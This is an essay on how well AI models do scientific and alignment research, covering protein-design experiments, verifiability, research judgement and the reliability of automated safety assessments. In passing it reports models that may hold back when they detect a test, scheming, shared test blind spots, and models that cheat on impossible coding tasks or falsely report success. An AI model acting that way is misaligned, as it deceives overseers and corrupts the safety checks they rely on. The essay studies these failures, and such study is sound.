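OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way to make proteins without growing living cells, a process that is hard to optimise. The model proposed experiments, the robots carried them out, and the results informed the next round. The cost of producing protein fell by 40%. The improved recipe was new and useful, but it came from repeated small adjustments.

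In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported a more ambitious experiment, in which the models designed very small proteins meant to attach to one of five human proteins. A partner laboratory made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*. The models worked out the shapes and sequences with reasoning and ordinary code, although specialist tools handled some important steps.

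A success rate of 10.9% is high enough to be useful. If every design had the same chance and the results were independent, a laboratory that tested 20 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.891²⁰ ≈ 0.90). The proteins are also new. But scientists already had specialised programs for designing proteins like these, so a general-purpose model that does part of the same work is mostly catching up with what people could already do. A protein that binds is also still a long way from a working drug.

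Experimental results are also harder to interpret than a proof-checker's output. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw data from biological experiments. OpenAI built it because many tests use the tidy charts and images that scientists choose for their papers, while ordinary laboratory work produces failed experiments, blurry evidence and contradictory observations. Someone has to judge whether an experiment worked even when its procedure is entirely known.

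#### Guessing results and inventing methods

A model could speed up biology without running any experiments if it were good at predicting their results. Bio-Probe is a test of this ability in which GPT-6.2 Astra estimated whether 21 unpublished experiments would support a hypothesis.

Suppose, for illustration, that one hypothesis in ten is right and a laboratory can test 20 a year. If it picks at random, it will confirm about two. If it tests the hypotheses the model rates most likely to be right, and 30% of them are, it will confirm six with the same amount of bench work. But Bio-Probe has only 21 results, so it can detect only a large ability to predict which hypotheses are right. Someone tossing a coin would call at least 14 of the 21 correctly about 9% of the time.

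EUREKA-Bench tests invention instead, by having the model devise ways to predict things like how stable a protein is, what an enzyme does or which bacteria a virus can infect. The system card passages that Turner quotes show that OpenAI cares most about methods that are both accurate and novel. It thinks open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody has thought to test for.

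The separate grade for novelty reflects a difference between the two fields. A valid proof of an open mathematical problem must be a new result, so checking the proof also establishes its novelty. An accurate method for predicting protein stability may already be standard, and no program can check that the way Lean checks a proof.

Both tests avoid slow laboratory work by using answers that somebody already has. Astra also worked in a simulated laboratory, which saves weeks at the bench but can reproduce only the biology its designers knew enough to include. A model that found something unexpected might be marked wrong.

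Progress on OpenAI's established biology tests was also slow that autumn. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the tests for known threats and slightly higher overall on those for new ones. He worries that models may hold back when they detect a test, so the true change could be larger.

### Does ease of checking explain the order?

Models may first master whatever people can easily check, whether or not anyone has done it before. This is a simple alternative to the idea that they master known things first.

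This could happen for two reasons. Developers train models by trial and error, which requires a score for each attempt. Once a model is trained, a quick check also lets its users keep the rare success and discard the rest. Suppose an idea has a 1% chance of working, so finding one that works takes 100 attempts on average. At three hours each, that is 300 hours of computing, which 100 agents working in parallel could finish in an afternoon. If each attempt takes two weeks in a laboratory and has to wait for the one before, the search takes nearly four years.

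How easily results can be checked explains much of the pattern in where models succeed that novelty doesn't. Models produced new knowledge in cryptography, where an attack can be checked by whether it recovers the key, and alignment agents did well when they had a score to improve. But novices with models struggled to repeat laboratory procedures that biologists have used for decades. If novelty were the main obstacle, these results should have been reversed.

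Still, ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. It helps with problems that are within a model's reach, but a problem can be out of reach for other reasons. Anyone can check the factors of a 2,048-bit RSA number with one multiplication, yet no model has found them. In his post on the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson calls P versus NP the greatest problem still unsolved. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and a proof would be no harder to put into Lean than any other.

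Mathematical results are easy to check, but mathematics also needs no equipment, its problems are stated precisely, and most of its knowledge is written down. Any of these differences from biology could explain why models got so far in mathematics. Laboratory automation can separate some of these explanations, because robots that test 100 ideas at once would cut the four-year search to two weeks without making biology more precise or better documented. If models then advance quickly in biology, slow testing was the main obstacle. GPT-5's cheaper recipe fits this explanation, but it is only one case.

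AI research is a better comparison. Much of it takes place entirely on computers, and models can easily read its literature, but nobody can write a complete test for whether a paper is important. If access to the physical world were the only obstacle, models should be nearly as good at open-ended AI research as they are at mathematics.

### A growing chasm?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether leading agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they object that most attempts to measure how close AI is to automating AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, which could make it look closer than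 it is.

The best support for them may come from the mathematics. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is correct, but so badly written that a leading expert couldn't follow it unaided. The text version of the Riemann proof was worse. On the same problems, the systems were superhuman at the work a computer could check but poor at the writing, which only a reader could judge. The two pandemic experts who asked GPT-6.2 Astra open-ended questions about new threats also found it weak, although it knows far more biology than most biologists.

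But rejection by reviewers is only moderate evidence. Leading AI conferences also reject most papers by people, though usually with less agreement among the reviewers. The rejected papers also date from July or earlier, before the models that produced the October and November proofs became known. A single round of tests can show a gap, but not whether it is growing. To find that out, Kapoor and colleagues would have to measure performance on both kinds of task repeatedly, on comparable scales. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

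Moshkovitz's experience is also evidence against a wide gap. She couldn't find a clear statement of what one part of the proof achieved, so she asked GPT-6 Astra, which assembled one from claims scattered across the paper. Explaining a hard argument to a particular reader is a fuzzy task, and the model did it well enough for her to make progress.

The search for a proof is fairly open-ended. Nobody told the model which construction to use, and it had no score halfway through to show that a bizarre new code was promising. Only the finished proof was easy to check. So a lack of original ideas can't fully explain why models are weak at open-ended research. More likely, they are bad at judging which results are worth having when no proof-checker or experiment can settle the question, and developers have few ways to train that judgement except by asking people, who often disagree.

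## Which parts of alignment research are more than routine work?

Alignment agents have done well when they had a score to improve, and models have proved famous theorems when a computer could check the result. The best argument that alignment research demands more than this is that it includes questions researchers can't settle with a score or a proof-checker, such as whether a model that has passed every test is safe to release.

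### How people tell good research from bad

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research according to how people find out whether it is any good.

| Category | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | They check whether a particular measurement improved | Making a model agree less often with users who are wrong |
| Normal science | They run experiments or check the mathematics | Finding out what else changes in a model trained to write insecure code |
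| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Proposing, years before models could do it well, that two AIs debate a hard question in front of a human judge |

The study of ten alignment failures by Chen and colleagues belongs in the first row, because their agents always had a score to raise.

The example of normal science is a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code became notably misaligned in general. Other researchers can't interpret this result from a single number. They have to judge whether the experiment was sound, work out which explanation fits the result, and then test that explanation's predictions.

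Conceptual research deals with questions that people can't settle by experiment or formal proof, at least not by the time they have to decide. They form a view, as philosophers do, without finding out whether it is correct. Carlsmith also counts overall safety strategies as conceptual research, along with much of the work of identifying what could go wrong.

These categories don't measure novelty. Einstein's theory of relativity changed the basic concepts of physics, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because people could test it with mathematics and observations. Research can also move from one category to another. Ideas about how a model might deceive its developers were once pure theory, but researchers can now test some of them on real models.

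### Reasons for optimism about experiments

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, and he thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science. People have a good record of judging such work. Biologists and physicists have come to agree on a great deal because new experiments keep ruling out wrong ideas.

Alignment researchers also have advantages that biologists lack. They can look inside a model as well as watch what it does, and they can repeat an experiment at the speed of a computer. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to automate biology and other sciences, so they will work on how to judge AI-made experiments anyway, and alignment researchers can use what those companies learn.

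He also sees limits to this. Companies might automate the other sciences too late to help. Mistakes in alignment can also do more damage. Developers can try again when a bad idea ruins an attempt to make a model more capable, but they may not get a second chance after relying on a bad safety argument.

Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will require much more conceptual research, which people have a much poorer record of judging. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good at alignment research as the top human experts without major conceptual advances, mostly through experiments like today's. That AI could then help with the remaining research. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which wouldn't necessarily require its builders to do much physics.

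### Is the next model safe?

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful. In their account, alignment researchers would have to deliver an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next model isn't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps assess the next, which developers release if the assessment is good enough.

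The estimate has to show a low risk, and it also has to be calibrated. If assessors gave 100 models a 99% chance of being safe, about 99 of them should turn out to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could fail to achieve this:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced model is safe, because that would mean releasing it where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what it does.
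2. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, and experiments on other models that they have deliberately made to misbehave. Someone has to judge how much each proxy reveals about the real model.
3. Someone also has to combine all this evidence, although many of the findings depend on the same methods and assumptions.
4. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both of these tasks, and AI trained on human judgement will pick up the flaws. The assessment will therefore contain errors that nobody notices.
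5. Experience may not correct the errors in time, because the first clear sign of one could be a dangerous model already in use.

This argument does not require an AI to sabotage the research. Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside, along with the possibility that humans and AI fail to find a way to align the next model. People would at least know about such a failure, whereas an undetected error would leave them confident that they had succeeded.

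Alignment differs from most science because it lacks safe feedback. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, an invisible medium thought to carry light waves. Their mistake lasted decades but did little harm, and experiments and new theory eventually corrected it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, suggests that because alignment research lacks safe feedback, AI might speed it up less than research on making models more capable. Developers who want a more capable model can usually try something, observe the outcome and adjust.

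How much this matters depends on how suddenly dangerous behaviour appears. If weaker models show milder versions of it first, people can learn from those safely. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on weaker models, but warn that the methods may stop working on models more capable than people.

### Five tests with one blind spot

Suppose developers run five tests on a model that has a dangerous flaw, and each test misses the flaw 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

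0.2⁵ = 0.00032 ≈ 0.03%

But the tests may all miss the flaw for the same reason, perhaps because the model recognises that it is being tested. In the worst case, whenever one test misses the flaw, they all do, so the chance that all five miss it is 20%, the same as for a single test.

Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose 5% of flaws are of a kind that none of the tests can detect, and the tests' other misses are independent. Each test still misses 20% of flaws overall, but the chance that all five miss a flaw is slightly over 5%. Running another five tests of the same type would hardly change that.

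The table shows the effect on the final assessment if one model in ten has the flaw and the tests never raise a false alarm.

| How the tests' misses are related | Chance that all five miss the flaw | Chance that a model that passes all five has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.03% | About 1 in 28,000 |
| A quarter come from a shared blind spot | 5% | About 1 in 180 |
| All come from a shared blind spot | 20% | About 1 in 46 |

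These figures are illustrative, but they show that assessors could underestimate a risk by a factor of 600 by wrongly assuming that the tests were independent, even if each test was done correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Together the papers look like very strong evidence, but if the theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

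AI judges already show this problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes a panel of nine models that shared so many errors that it was worth about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation r, a standard formula gives the worth of n judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Nine judges are worth two votes when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes, so more certainty would require a different kind of evidence.

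### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make errors and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the problem could be worse with AI:

- Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice.
- Models make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would give the test away to the model taking it. Reviewers may not think to look for this.
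- Agents that share training data, or are copies of the same model, are likely to make the same mistakes.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can, so the connections between findings become harder to trace.
- A solution for very advanced AI may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Some evidence supports the first reason. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers. Human reviewers might have done better. Bowkis and colleagues also cite results from impossible programming tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. The testers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but researchers usually don't know whether an open problem can be solved.

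The last reason is more speculative, though people already couldn't follow the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and published in November 2026. A proof-checker could confirm every step of that proof, but nothing similar exists for a safety assessment.

People who know that AI research contains hidden errors can trust it less. That would protect them from overconfidence, but they would also lose much of the benefit of having so much more research.

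### Novelty, judgement and trustworthiness

The claim that useful research must go beyond what any expert knows is about novelty. A safety assessment also requires judgement and trustworthiness, and a model can have any one of these three qualities without the others. Judgement is the ability to tell good work from bad when no test can settle the question. Work is trustworthy if people have good reason to rely on it even when they can't check it themselves.

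A surveyor who decides whether a cracked wall makes a house unsafe needs judgement, but discovers nothing that would surprise another surveyor. Counting votes in a village election takes no originality and very little judgement, but the villagers have to be able to trust whoever does it. A proof of an open problem is novel, but if it is written in Lean, nobody has to trust the person or model that found it.

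Assessing a model like today's is most like writing the surveyor's report. It may not need any new test or theory, but someone has to judge what the results mean, and others have to rely on that judgement. Novelty matters more for systems far beyond today's, because existing methods may stop working once people can't understand what a model is doing. Barnett and Gillen are discussing this more distant problem when they say they expect alignment to need new mathematics.

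A more capable model will probably have more new ideas and better judgement. It won't necessarily be more trustworthy, because it may also be better at producing work that only looks right. Carlsmith points out that people judge a colleague's research by more than its content, since they often have good evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. They may have less evidence of this kind about an AI.

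Trustworthiness therefore depends partly on what people know about a model and how it works, and they can make a model more trustworthy without making it more capable. Keeping records of the model's work helps. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports a test by Luo and colleagues of how well audits detect hidden flaws in the methods of AI-made research. Audits based on the finished paper alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. When the auditors also had records of how the AI had done the work, they were right 81.5% of the time.

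### Don't humans make the same errors?

Human research isn't especially reliable either. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, human reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in papers, and training helped little. The review also cites a 2018 study in which researchers could reproduce the results of only 26% of 204 papers from the journal *Science*.

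AI reviewers may already be better than people at finding planted errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught about 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers. Two reviewing models designed for machine learning caught less than 3% in either field. These trials used different papers and errors from the trials with people, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Litvak also didn't measure how often the systems objected to something correct.

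Together, Litvak's systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, so some caught errors that others missed. But in the seven that they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. This is worrying for safety assessments, because the most serious problem in one may be a test that nobody ran.

Trials with planted errors also can't show how often reviewers miss errors that no expert would recognise, because nobody can plant an error without recognising it. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human researchers would make serious errors without AI. Human fallibility is a good reason not to hold AI to a standard that people have never met, but it doesn't make an assessment safe to rely on.

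### Splitting fuzzy tasks into crisp ones

Researchers may be able to avoid some fuzzy judgements by finding something to measure. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike points out that they have already done this in several areas of alignment. For instance, PGR measures how much a student model can learn from a weak teacher, and agents that try to provoke bad behaviour give a rough measure of how aligned a finished model is. He suggests that in other areas, researchers could write a marking scheme, let agents optimise for it, and rewrite it whenever the agents find a way to cheat.

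A commenter on the post objects that PGR doesn't reflect what makes the problem hard. Whether or not the commenter is right, someone still has to judge how much a proxy such as PGR reveals about what people care about. Leike admits that Anthropic hadn't made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its research on supervising AI had focused on them for much of 2025.

Another approach is to break a large judgement into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they expect some parts to stay fuzzy. For example, experts could disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next model, even if the experiment was flawless.

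Someone then has to combine the answers. In a deductive argument this is simple, because the conclusion follows if every step is right. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, as in the example of the five tests, and Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods don't handle this satisfactorily. One of their suggestions is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people could check more easily.

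Carlsmith also doubts that splitting a task always works. He thinks a giant team of average online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical area of physics, even if someone divided the job into many small tasks. But he notes that at first people would only need to evaluate research at the level of the top human experts, which should be substantially easier than evaluating superhuman research. Agents could also run many experiments to find out which checking methods work best.

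Researchers can test a new method of checking work because a task that is hard for most people to judge may be easy for a specialist. They can give the task to non-experts, let them use the method, and have the specialist mark the results.

### Is models' judgement improving?

Leike wrote in January 2026 that decisions based on research taste took up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. Taste is a researcher's sense of which problems and experiments are worthwhile and what the results mean. He thought people could make up for a model's poor taste by letting it try many things that a better researcher would skip, then repeat the most interesting results many times. Repetition helps rule out chance results, but an experiment based on a false assumption can give the same misleading result every time.

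Models may soon need less of this help. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight problems typical of AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test designed each experiment and drew conclusions from the result. A separate agent, the same one throughout, wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

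Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. If that attempt took 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model took 10, the model's multiplier would be 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

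This is good evidence that models can judge what to try next when they know what they are aiming for. It is weaker evidence that they have the judgement a safety assessment needs, because Jaffe and Sherburn scored the attempts by outcome. Scoring by outcome made sense because most earlier tests of research judgement had asked models to rank finished papers or match experts' preferences, and Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to know whether a model's choices worked. They therefore designed problems whose results a program could score reliably, typically in under ten minutes. People had already chosen the problems and decided what counted as success.

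On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score from the models. The models almost always built their own tests to replace it, but Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

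An AI judge classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, and most combined published techniques. So Opus 5.5 showed better judgement than the experts on these problems without inventing anything, which is further evidence that judgement and originality are different abilities.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between guessing that the next score will equal the last one and making the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by about October 2030.

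Bowkis and colleagues discuss training models to make predictions of this kind about alignment experiments, in the hope that the models would also learn to judge whether another model is safe. But a model that perfectly predicted the results of today's honesty tests would have learned only how models behave in those tests. If the tests don't reliably measure honesty, the model's predictions won't either.
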